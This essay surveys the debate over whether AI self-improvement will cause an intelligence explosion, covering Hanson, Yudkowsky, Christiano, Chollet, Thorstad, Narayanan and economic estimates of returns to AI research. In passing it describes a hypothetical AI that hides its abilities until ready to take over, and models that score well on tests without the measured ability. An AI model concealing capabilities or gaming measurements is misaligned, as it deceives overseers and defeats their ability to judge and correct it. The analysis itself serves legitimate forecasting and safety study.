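The review scores Hanson slightly higher overall. His lead is larger on sharing and computing power, which matter most here because they affect whether one project can leave the rest behind. When laboratories use similar designs, an improvement that one discovers will usually work for the others. Nobody can secretly train a leading model on a desktop computer. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era of AI, depended on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network than they otherwise could have.

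Yudkowsky later said that AI had needed so much computing power because of its researchers' limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and a superintelligence might find methods that need far less. But somebody would first have to build a very capable machine using the computing power that human methods require, while competing with many others.

Yudkowsky has a stronger case on generality. He says Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many subjects, so something like GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many kinds of task, should not have existed. The review found no clear statement in the debate that simple designs would generalize so well, so Yudkowsky gets only partial credit for predicting it. Generality still matters to his argument because a general system can help with many parts of AI research.

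The leading laboratories are close to each other, which also favors Hanson, though one well-known example is weaker evidence than it looks. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced AI systems that had solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Two systems of quite different ability could therefore have scored the same. The results still mean that at least two companies had reached gold-medal standard at the same time.

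None of this settles what will happen once machines do most of the research. Even after years of close competition, one rival could quickly pull ahead if its AI improved itself much faster than the others'.

### Christiano's definition of slow

Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its first grant to MIRI, argued for gradual change in a 2018 blog post, without relying on emulations. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander later summarized Christiano's views in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

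World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth in recorded history, and Bostrom would probably call it moderate. AI would also become important sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would be transforming the economy before superintelligence arrived.

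Christiano argues that a worse version of something is usually easier to build and nearly as useful. AI that helps a little with improving AI will therefore come first, then AI that is mediocre at it, then AI that is great at it. If a company could take over the world with its latest system, somebody could have made an enormous profit six months earlier from a slightly weaker and cheaper one, and probably would have, with so much to gain.

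Suppose that human researchers make one unit of progress a year and that AI's contribution doubles every year. AI then accounts for a fifth of all progress two years before it catches up with the humans, and a third one year before. People would notice and have some time to react. But if AI's contribution doubled every day, its share would rise from a fifth to half in two days. Christiano's argument that people would have warning therefore depends on AI's usefulness growing at roughly its present pace until AI overtakes people.

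Christiano expected the pace to increase afterward. If AI doubled the speed of the whole field, he thought, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. The intervals shrink in the same way as in the speed explosion. Christiano accepts that AI will help improve itself, but he expects this feedback to build up from something people can already see.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, tested the pattern against history by looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The Middle Ages almost qualify. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years, but only because it had fallen since 1100. It had already doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output figures for such early dates are rough, and even a perfect record would be weak evidence about a technology that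 can do research.

Hanson's next growth mode could easily fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Suppose a new sector starts out as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every month, while everything else continues to double every 15 years. After ten months the new sector is as large as the rest of the economy, so total output has doubled in less than a year. In the four years before those ten months, output had grown by only about 20%. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition even if ten thousand firms shared in it. If the new mode blended in gradually, as industry did on Hanson's preferred fit, the economy could complete a four-year doubling first. The speed of economic change is therefore a separate question from how widely people share the gains, though writers on takeoff often treat the two as one.

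### Recursion without a self

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave another reason to think rapid improvement need not happen inside a single machine. He started from the way people produce AI systems, through research and development, whereas most writers on superintelligence had imagined a mind with goals.

Research and development consists of tasks, such as designing a network, preparing data and testing the result, that companies can automate one at a time. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, argues that this leads to "recursive technology improvement," because better AI services help to develop the next ones. Eventually the process could supply a service for any task people want done. Drexler thought that this ability to develop new services on demand would itself amount to general intelligence, even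 if no single system could do everything.

Good's ultraintelligent machine designs its own successor. In Drexler's picture, one AI service might write code for another, and a third might test that code, but none of them needs a lasting goal or any interest in what it will become. Growth could still be very fast. People would decide what to develop next, which would give them more chances to intervene, though they might give up that role if it slowed them down.

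*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by someone who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, calls it important but is skeptical about many of his conclusions. One problem is that customers may prefer a single agent that can carry out a long project to a collection of services they have to coordinate. Today's AI only partly fits Drexler's picture. Companies sell it as a service and use it to write software and run experiments, but a single large model often does all of these tasks. Drexler has since said that language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thinks his general account still fits.

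### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in September 2021, first in written comments on the 2018 post and then in a long online conversation. He argued that a forerunner with 95% of an invention's technology may have almost none of its effect, though he did not deny that every invention has forerunners. For example, chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they are not close to reaching the moon.

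Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees by saying that evolution was not selecting them for the ability to do science or build technology, so a small change could make their descendants far better at both. He argued that AI companies want their products to be as useful as possible and would not overlook such an easy improvement. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change to an ape's brain had still opened up a huge range of abilities at once, so there must be designs like that for AI developers to find.

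Alexander tried to scale the evolution of human intelligence to the history of AI. Apes took about seven million years to get from chimpanzee level to human level, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. He called the comparison forced, but it implied that even gradual progress from chimpanzee level to human level would be too fast to pass Christiano's test. He ultimately agreed with Christiano that the example should not carry much weight.

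Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the multiplier k separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows. A mediocre self-improver might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one. Alexander was not convinced. Tools that help programmers write code already speed up AI research a little, and interns can do much of the work in a laboratory that still needs a brilliant professor for the rest, which suggests gradual progress. He thought that anyone who expected a sudden jump just ahead needed specific evidence for it. That seems fair, although both sides are short of evidence.

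Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether sudden leaps can happen in a crowded industry. Yudkowsky's examples of such leaps included the Wright brothers' airplane, the atomic bomb and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which improved abruptly on its predecessors. Christiano said that AlphaGo came from a large company team entering a field where individual programmers had done most of the work. He expected far fewer such surprises once companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, because they would already have tried the easy improvements. Yudkowsky thought the decisive invention might still come from a part of the field where hardly anyone was investing. Companies have since spent on the scale Christiano had in mind, which makes a cheap breakthrough that everyone else has missed less likely but does not rule it out.

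Yudkowsky replied that economic output might never show the change, which would make his theory harder to test. Regulators can delay self-driving cars for years, and many places restrict house building no matter how cheaply a machine could do it. An AI that planned to take over might also hide its abilities until it was ready. He expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until the world suddenly ended. Christiano offered to make predictions using any other measure Yudkowsky chose, such as the number of jobs AI does or how much people pay for it.

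Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on, since both expected steady progress in the near future, but they eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on a slow, smooth increase in scale.

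Yudkowsky won the bet, and according to a comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result after the 2025 contest. Under Christiano's scoring, if one person gave an event twice the probability that the other did and it happened, that person's relative weight should double. He warned that even this might be too much, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. He had also pointed out that few people were working on automated theorem proving when they made the bet, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about fields where many people work. He had said he would change his mind less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

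## The case against expecting an explosion

Hanson and Christiano doubted that one machine would become far more capable than the rest, but both expected AI to make the economy grow faster than ever before. Other critics see no good reason to expect runaway growth of any kind. Some of them expect superhuman AI within decades and dispute only the claim that each improvement will make the next one come faster.

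### A brain in a jar

"The impossibility of intelligence explosion," a November 2017 essay by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that the theory treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers can improve on its own. In Chollet's view, a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain by itself achieves little. He noted that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He also argued that if brainpower were what holds everyone back, people with exceptional IQs would take over the world, which they don't.

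Chollet also thought recursive self-improvement had been under way for centuries, because scientists build tools that help them do more science. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. Each field becomes harder to learn, and its specialists find it harder to work together. He expected AI to become part of this process without changing its pace. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between a person's own cognitive capacity, which has not changed much, and "techne," the ability to solve problems with technology.

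Kevin Kelly questioned whether intelligence is a single quantity. In a 2017 essay for *Wired*, he described it as a mixture of many abilities, and said that a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns surpasses any human in one of them. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and engineers have no single quantity to increase.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem is a trivial fact about random problems and shows nothing useful about the limits of AI.

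Yudkowsky used coin tosses to explain why some minds are more general than others in a world with patterns, even if none is best at everything. Suppose one program always gives a 73% chance of heads, which is ideal for one particular coin. Another follows an eighteenth-century rule and, after M heads and N tails, puts the chance of heads at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). It starts at 50% and gives 72.5% after 73 heads in 100 tosses. By then it is almost as good as the first program, and it would have adapted equally well to any other biased coin. A person can also notice that a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT repeats, which neither program can do. All this learning would be useless in a world of pure chance.

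As for exceptional people, Yudkowsky pointed out that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between an average person and von Neumann is weak evidence about a brain a hundred times as large. Anyone who reasoned the same way from the cleverest chimpanzee would conclude that no human could walk on the Moon. He also thought Chollet overestimated large groups. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

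Yudkowsky's favorite example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can quickly play millions of practice games. It can't practice biology or economics that way. Language models fit Chollet's picture better because they depend on human writing. He was probably right that minds depend on a civilization, but a language model absorbs far more of that civilization's culture than any person could, and its developers can copy it, so it doesn't face the same limits as a person.

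Chollet and Yudkowsky agreed that recent science has not sped up. Yudkowsky blamed badly run institutions. He imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had no faster laboratories, and guessed, without data, that progress might speed up fiftyfold. The example still exposes a weakness in Chollet's claim that brains were never "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, because that claim implies that the extra thinking would make hardly any difference.

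### Being clever and becoming cleverer

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected superhuman AI in thirty or forty years but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves." In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gave six arguments against an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to each one in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had made almost the same arguments the year before Walsh. He concluded that a singularity was somewhat more likely than Walsh thought.

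Walsh argued that skill at a task differs from skill at improving that skill, and he considered this one of the strongest arguments. Neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this had not improved the learning algorithms, which still depended on human ingenuity. People, too, can learn a new subject much more easily than they can improve their ability to learn, and raw scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. Yampolskiy replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He granted that nobody knew how much improvement was possible, and called Walsh's argument probably the strongest of the six objections.

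Walsh's example of a speech recognizer is dated. The recognizer could not work on its own algorithm because it could only recognize speech, whereas today's models write software and run experiments. But his distinction between performing a task and improving one's ability to perform it is still sound. A model may become twice as good at programming without making AI research twice as fast, which is the gap in Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

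Walsh also argued, adapting Vinge's example, that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that a machine might also have better mental representations, and so think better than people as well as faster. Walsh also saw no reason why the human level should be a tipping point, given how often science has shown that people are not special. Yampolskiy defended the human level on the grounds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can. That doesn't help much, because the same is true of a cheap home computer with unlimited memory. A better reply is that humans currently do AI research. Once a machine can replace them, its owners can expand the research workforce as fast as they can buy chips, whether or not human brains are special.

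Walsh also expected diminishing returns, and like McDermott he pointed out that ever smaller improvements may never pass a certain limit. Yampolskiy answered that shrinking steps can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …. This is true, but the series grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. A machine that improved this way would have no ceiling, but it would not explode unless each generation arrived much sooner than the one before.

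The remaining arguments are about limits. Physics restricts any machine, and there may also be undiscovered limits similar to the apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. Some problems are impossible for any ordinary computer, and others would take too long to solve in practice. If solving a puzzle with n pieces takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more pieces in the same time. Walsh conceded that these results mostly describe the worst case, and that programs often find good enough answers by shortcuts, though even shortcuts fail on some problems. These limits do not rule out a machine far above the human level. People are subject to the same limits, and Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to them.

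### The burden of proof

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants more than most critics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude above that of people. In a 2022 draft, he called the assumptions behind this claim "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in it. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024, he calls them "undersupported" and recommends low credence. He gives five reasons for his doubt in both versions.

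He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Fast growth has often tapered off in the past. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity on November 13, 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

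Someone who expects an explosion can reply that predictions of an ordinary future should meet the same standard. Such a future requires progress in AI to stay within a fairly narrow range for decades after machines take over the research, and nobody has strong evidence for that either. But this reply only supports uncertainty about an explosion, which is compatible with Thorstad's argument against confidently expecting one.

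Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the remaining discoveries would be hard for anyone to make. The futurist Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to current data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The usual reply is that the number of researchers would also grow. Whether it would grow fast enough can be judged only from measured rates.

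Thorstad's third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Suppose nine-tenths of a job can be sped up and the rest can't. Doing that part 10 times as fast makes the whole job about 5 times as fast, doing it 100 times as fast makes the whole job about 9 times as fast, and no speedup can make the whole job more than 10 times as fast. Chip factories and power stations are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. This is a good argument against infinite speed but a weaker one against dramatic change, since research that went even nine times as fast would do a decade's work in about thirteen months. Researchers would also have good reason to look for ways around the slow part.

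The fourth reason is that physics limits progress in today's kind of hardware. Some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips are already hard to cool. These limits constrain better software less, and the human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on about twenty watts.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil.

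This argument depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers's did. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in this ratio. An intelligence explosion depends on how much research a machine can do, which neither scale measures.

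Thorstad then addresses the defenses that Chalmers and Bostrom offered. He points out that Chalmers's example of Turing is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that machine intelligence would be easy to improve. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too weak to support an explosion, because faster hardware or a bigger library would improve a machine without making it superintelligent. Others, such as the possibility that programmers lack only one key insight, seem to him to restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

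Thorstad's last criticism concerns history. Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity had been doubling every eighteen months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's Law. In his formula, recalcitrance then halves whenever capacity doubles, the case that leads to infinite growth. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's Law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. That correction is too small to support Thorstad's conclusion, because transistor counts grew more than a millionfold over the period, so the effort needed to add each transistor still fell enormously. Thorstad does weaken Bostrom's argument with his other point, that multiplying the number of transistors by a million does not multiply intelligence by the same amount.

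Thorstad thinks his conclusion makes it harder to argue that AI will cause human extinction, because people would have more time to respond, rival systems would have more time to catch up, and safety research done today might not suit the machines of the future. He does not think it means AI is safe.

### A legend, a religion or a distraction

Writing for the website Edge in 2015, Daniel Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a thrilling ending. He thought the idea distracted people from the present danger of handing authority to machines that did not understand what they were doing. In 2023 he called for laws against AI systems that pass themselves off as people.

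Jaron Lanier, who had accused Kurzweil of choosing convenient data, described the singularity in a 2010 *New York Times* essay as a new religion among engineers. He argued that talk of machine minds hides the people whose work the machines depend on, such as translators, who receive nothing when their work is used to train translation software. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray compared Kurzweil's hope of escaping death through technology with the séances of Victorian scientists and the Bolsheviks' plans to remake humanity.

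By 2016, critics commonly complained that the singularity was a religious idea. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites several scholars who hold this view, along with the popular joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds." *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that many people see recent advances in AI as signs of a singularity because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had spent years preparing them to.

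The comparison fits Kurzweil, who hopes that people will live forever, much better than it fits Good or Chalmers. In any case, a belief's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Chalmers's premises mention neither salvation nor immortality, and a critic still has to say which of them is false. The charge of distraction is more serious because money and attention are limited, but it assumes that an explosion is unlikely, so it can't be evidence that one is.

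In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of the field. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009 and was skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. It complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" at the expense of more ordinary opportunities and problems, but recommended research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems.

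Horvitz later helped launch the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, at Stanford University. Its first report, in 2016, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health and policing. The study panel found no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It said nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to soon.

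These were careful judgments by people who knew the technology, but not everyone in the field agreed. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Thorstad cites, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. More than half thought a weaker version of the explosion argument had a more than 40% chance of being correct.

### AI as normal technology

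The most influential current alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet instead of a "separate species." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but they think it will take decades because companies have to turn inventions into products, and workers, customers and regulators have to adapt to them.

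Narayanan restated the case in July 2026 at a major machine learning conference in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously, but distinguished four things that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none implies any of the others. "Recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. It could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes to its own design, as software has done for years, or one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in the phrase is.

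Narayanan mainly argues that the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. A new drug needs clinical trials that can take ten to fifteen years. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the exact weather a year ahead, however clever the forecaster. His team also found that AI agents had become far more accurate over about two years but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. He estimates that writing code was perhaps a third of the work in software, and people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for it.

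In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, and some readers took it to show an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress and self-improvement are different things. He expects that AI will take over any task people can specify, and that people will do the work in between that they can't specify. He values this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he suggests that governments regulate any attempt to remove it.

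*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are slow at first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, makes a different objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that present models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. But he thinks narrow skill is enough if it includes AI research, where a machine can check its own progress, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text it has not seen. He argues that the results would then spread to other abilities, just as a network design invented for translation also worked for images. A critic, Cindy Wu, told him that choosing measurements nobody can game is most of the work. Her objection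 is fair because a model can score well on a test without gaining the ability the test was meant to measure.

Narayanan's external obstacles make a good case against a sudden transformation of the economy, but a much weaker one against a sudden rise in what machines can do. Clinical trials, for example, would delay a cure for cancer but would not stop a machine from improving its software. His case against a sudden rise in capability relies on the human bottleneck, which lasts only as long as people can't specify the remaining work or choose not to hand it over to machines.

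### Who has changed sides

Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* drew many people into AI, was for years one of the best-known doubters. He organized a debate on Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions at Stanford in 2000. As late as 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless." A year later he told an interviewer that some of his deepest beliefs were collapsing, and that he was frightened that AI would soon leave humanity far behind. He had believed that machines were a very long way from human thought and that thinking needed elaborate loops, and he was shocked by what came out of networks that pass signals in one direction to produce each word.

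Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also concluded in 2023 that human-level AI was much closer than they had assumed. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The AAAI panel had reached nearly the opposite view seventeen years earlier. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's opinion changed even faster. In October 2025 he said that useful AI agents were a decade away, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, but two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer."

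Claims about what machines can't do have fared badly. Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, and he designed a series of puzzles called ARC to test for intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported in 2025 that the best models scored only 1–2% on the second version. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the third, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Narayanan said in a July 2026 talk that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great flashes of insight in human science. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another conjecture,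 from 1979, five hours apart. That conjecture concerns the limits of efficient computation, which is also the subject of one of Walsh's arguments.

Hofstadter, Hinton and Karpathy changed their minds about what machines can do and how soon. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks and Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up do not depend on those questions, and Walsh made his case while expecting superhuman machines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a machine can solve an extremely hard problem, but to tell whether an explosion is coming, one would need to know how much a better machine shortens the time to the next improvement.

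## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into technical progress, and people who study the intelligence explosion now apply it to AI software. Better AI adds to the research effort, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining problems get harder. Progress speeds up only if the extra research effort more than makes up for this growing difficulty.

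### The growth equation

Let S be the efficiency of AI software. If a new method gets the same work out of half the computing power, S doubles. Let E be the total research effort. The model is then:

(dS/dt) / S = k Eᵃ S⁻ᵇ

The left side is the growth rate of software, and *k* is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers progress twice as fast. If *a* is 0.5, they progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If *b* is 1, a team of fixed size progresses at half its old rate once software has doubled.

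To keep growth steady, a company therefore has to keep adding researchers. With a = 1 and b = 2, it needs four times as many for each doubling of software, so each doubling of effort produces half a doubling of software. The ratio r = a/b, here 1/2, is called the *returns to research*. If growth was fairly steady, r can also be estimated from history by dividing the number of times software doubled by the number of times effort doubled.

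Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S to the power of a − b, so it rises over time only if a is greater than b, which means r is greater than 1. The table shows three cases with a = 1.

| b | r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
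|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |

In the top row, the infinite series of doublings ends after about 3.4 years, when software would be infinitely efficient. That can't happen, because any useful program has to carry out some minimum number of operations. As software approaches that minimum, b has to rise and r has to fall below 1. An r above 1 therefore implies a burst of accelerating progress, but the size of the burst depends on how far today's software is from the minimum, which nobody knows.

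The equation resembles Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, but researchers can put numbers into it. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on investing in intelligence and name the curves it thought history had ruled out. His main evidence, the evolution of the human brain, does not give a value for a or b.

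### Harder does not mean slower

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists compared the growth of research effort with the growth of output in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. In nearly every case, the same number of researchers produced slower growth than before. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the economists' figures imply an r of about 0.32 for the whole economy, while Epoch AI's own recalculation gave 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last.

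But the finding that ideas are getting harder to find means only that b is above zero, which is true in every row of the table. Chip research became much harder between 1971 and 2014, yet r was still close to 5. Research effort rose eighteenfold, a figure Thorstad cited against Bostrom, which is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort.

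The chip example shows that the most common argument against an intelligence explosion, that research gets harder, is incomplete without comparing how fast research gets harder with how fast AI gets better. The example doesn't establish that chip progress is about to accelerate explosively, because better chips also require new factories, which research alone can't provide, and doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the research an AI can do.

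### Estimates for software

Epoch AI's best data on software came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play one another. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. Its estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error above that estimate, so the result is weak evidence against an explosion.

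Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The central estimates were all above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress and used the number of people publishing in the field to measure research effort. The vision data also measured how efficiently people could train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently it can run them.

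In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought. They argued that once AI had fully taken over AI research, the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow sharply at the bottom of that range and accelerate explosively at the top.

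Much of the uncertainty is about what to count as research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models in two ways. When they counted published papers, even the low end of their range was above 1. Using OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, they got an r of about 0.96. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, or a little over threefold combined, while software efficiency grew about threefold.

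Neither method captures all the research. Papers on language miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which pass signals around layers of a network and owe much to work on computer vision. OpenAI's accounts don't cover what it learned from universities and rivals. Ho and Whitfill thought academic research had probably grown more slowly than the companies' research, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r.

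The growth of software efficiency, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected several estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also calculated that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows what r would be under each estimate, using their assumption that research effort tripled every year. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

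| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues chose the middle row, which puts r almost exactly on the threshold. The bottom row is probably too high because it combines a recent rate of progress with an older rate of growth in effort. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort has been growing much faster than threefold, a tenfold gain in efficiency is weaker evidence of a high r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that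 relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by almost a factor of ten.

### Better data and larger machines

Better data may account for much of these gains, which people usually describe as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer methods. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions could differ for leading models.

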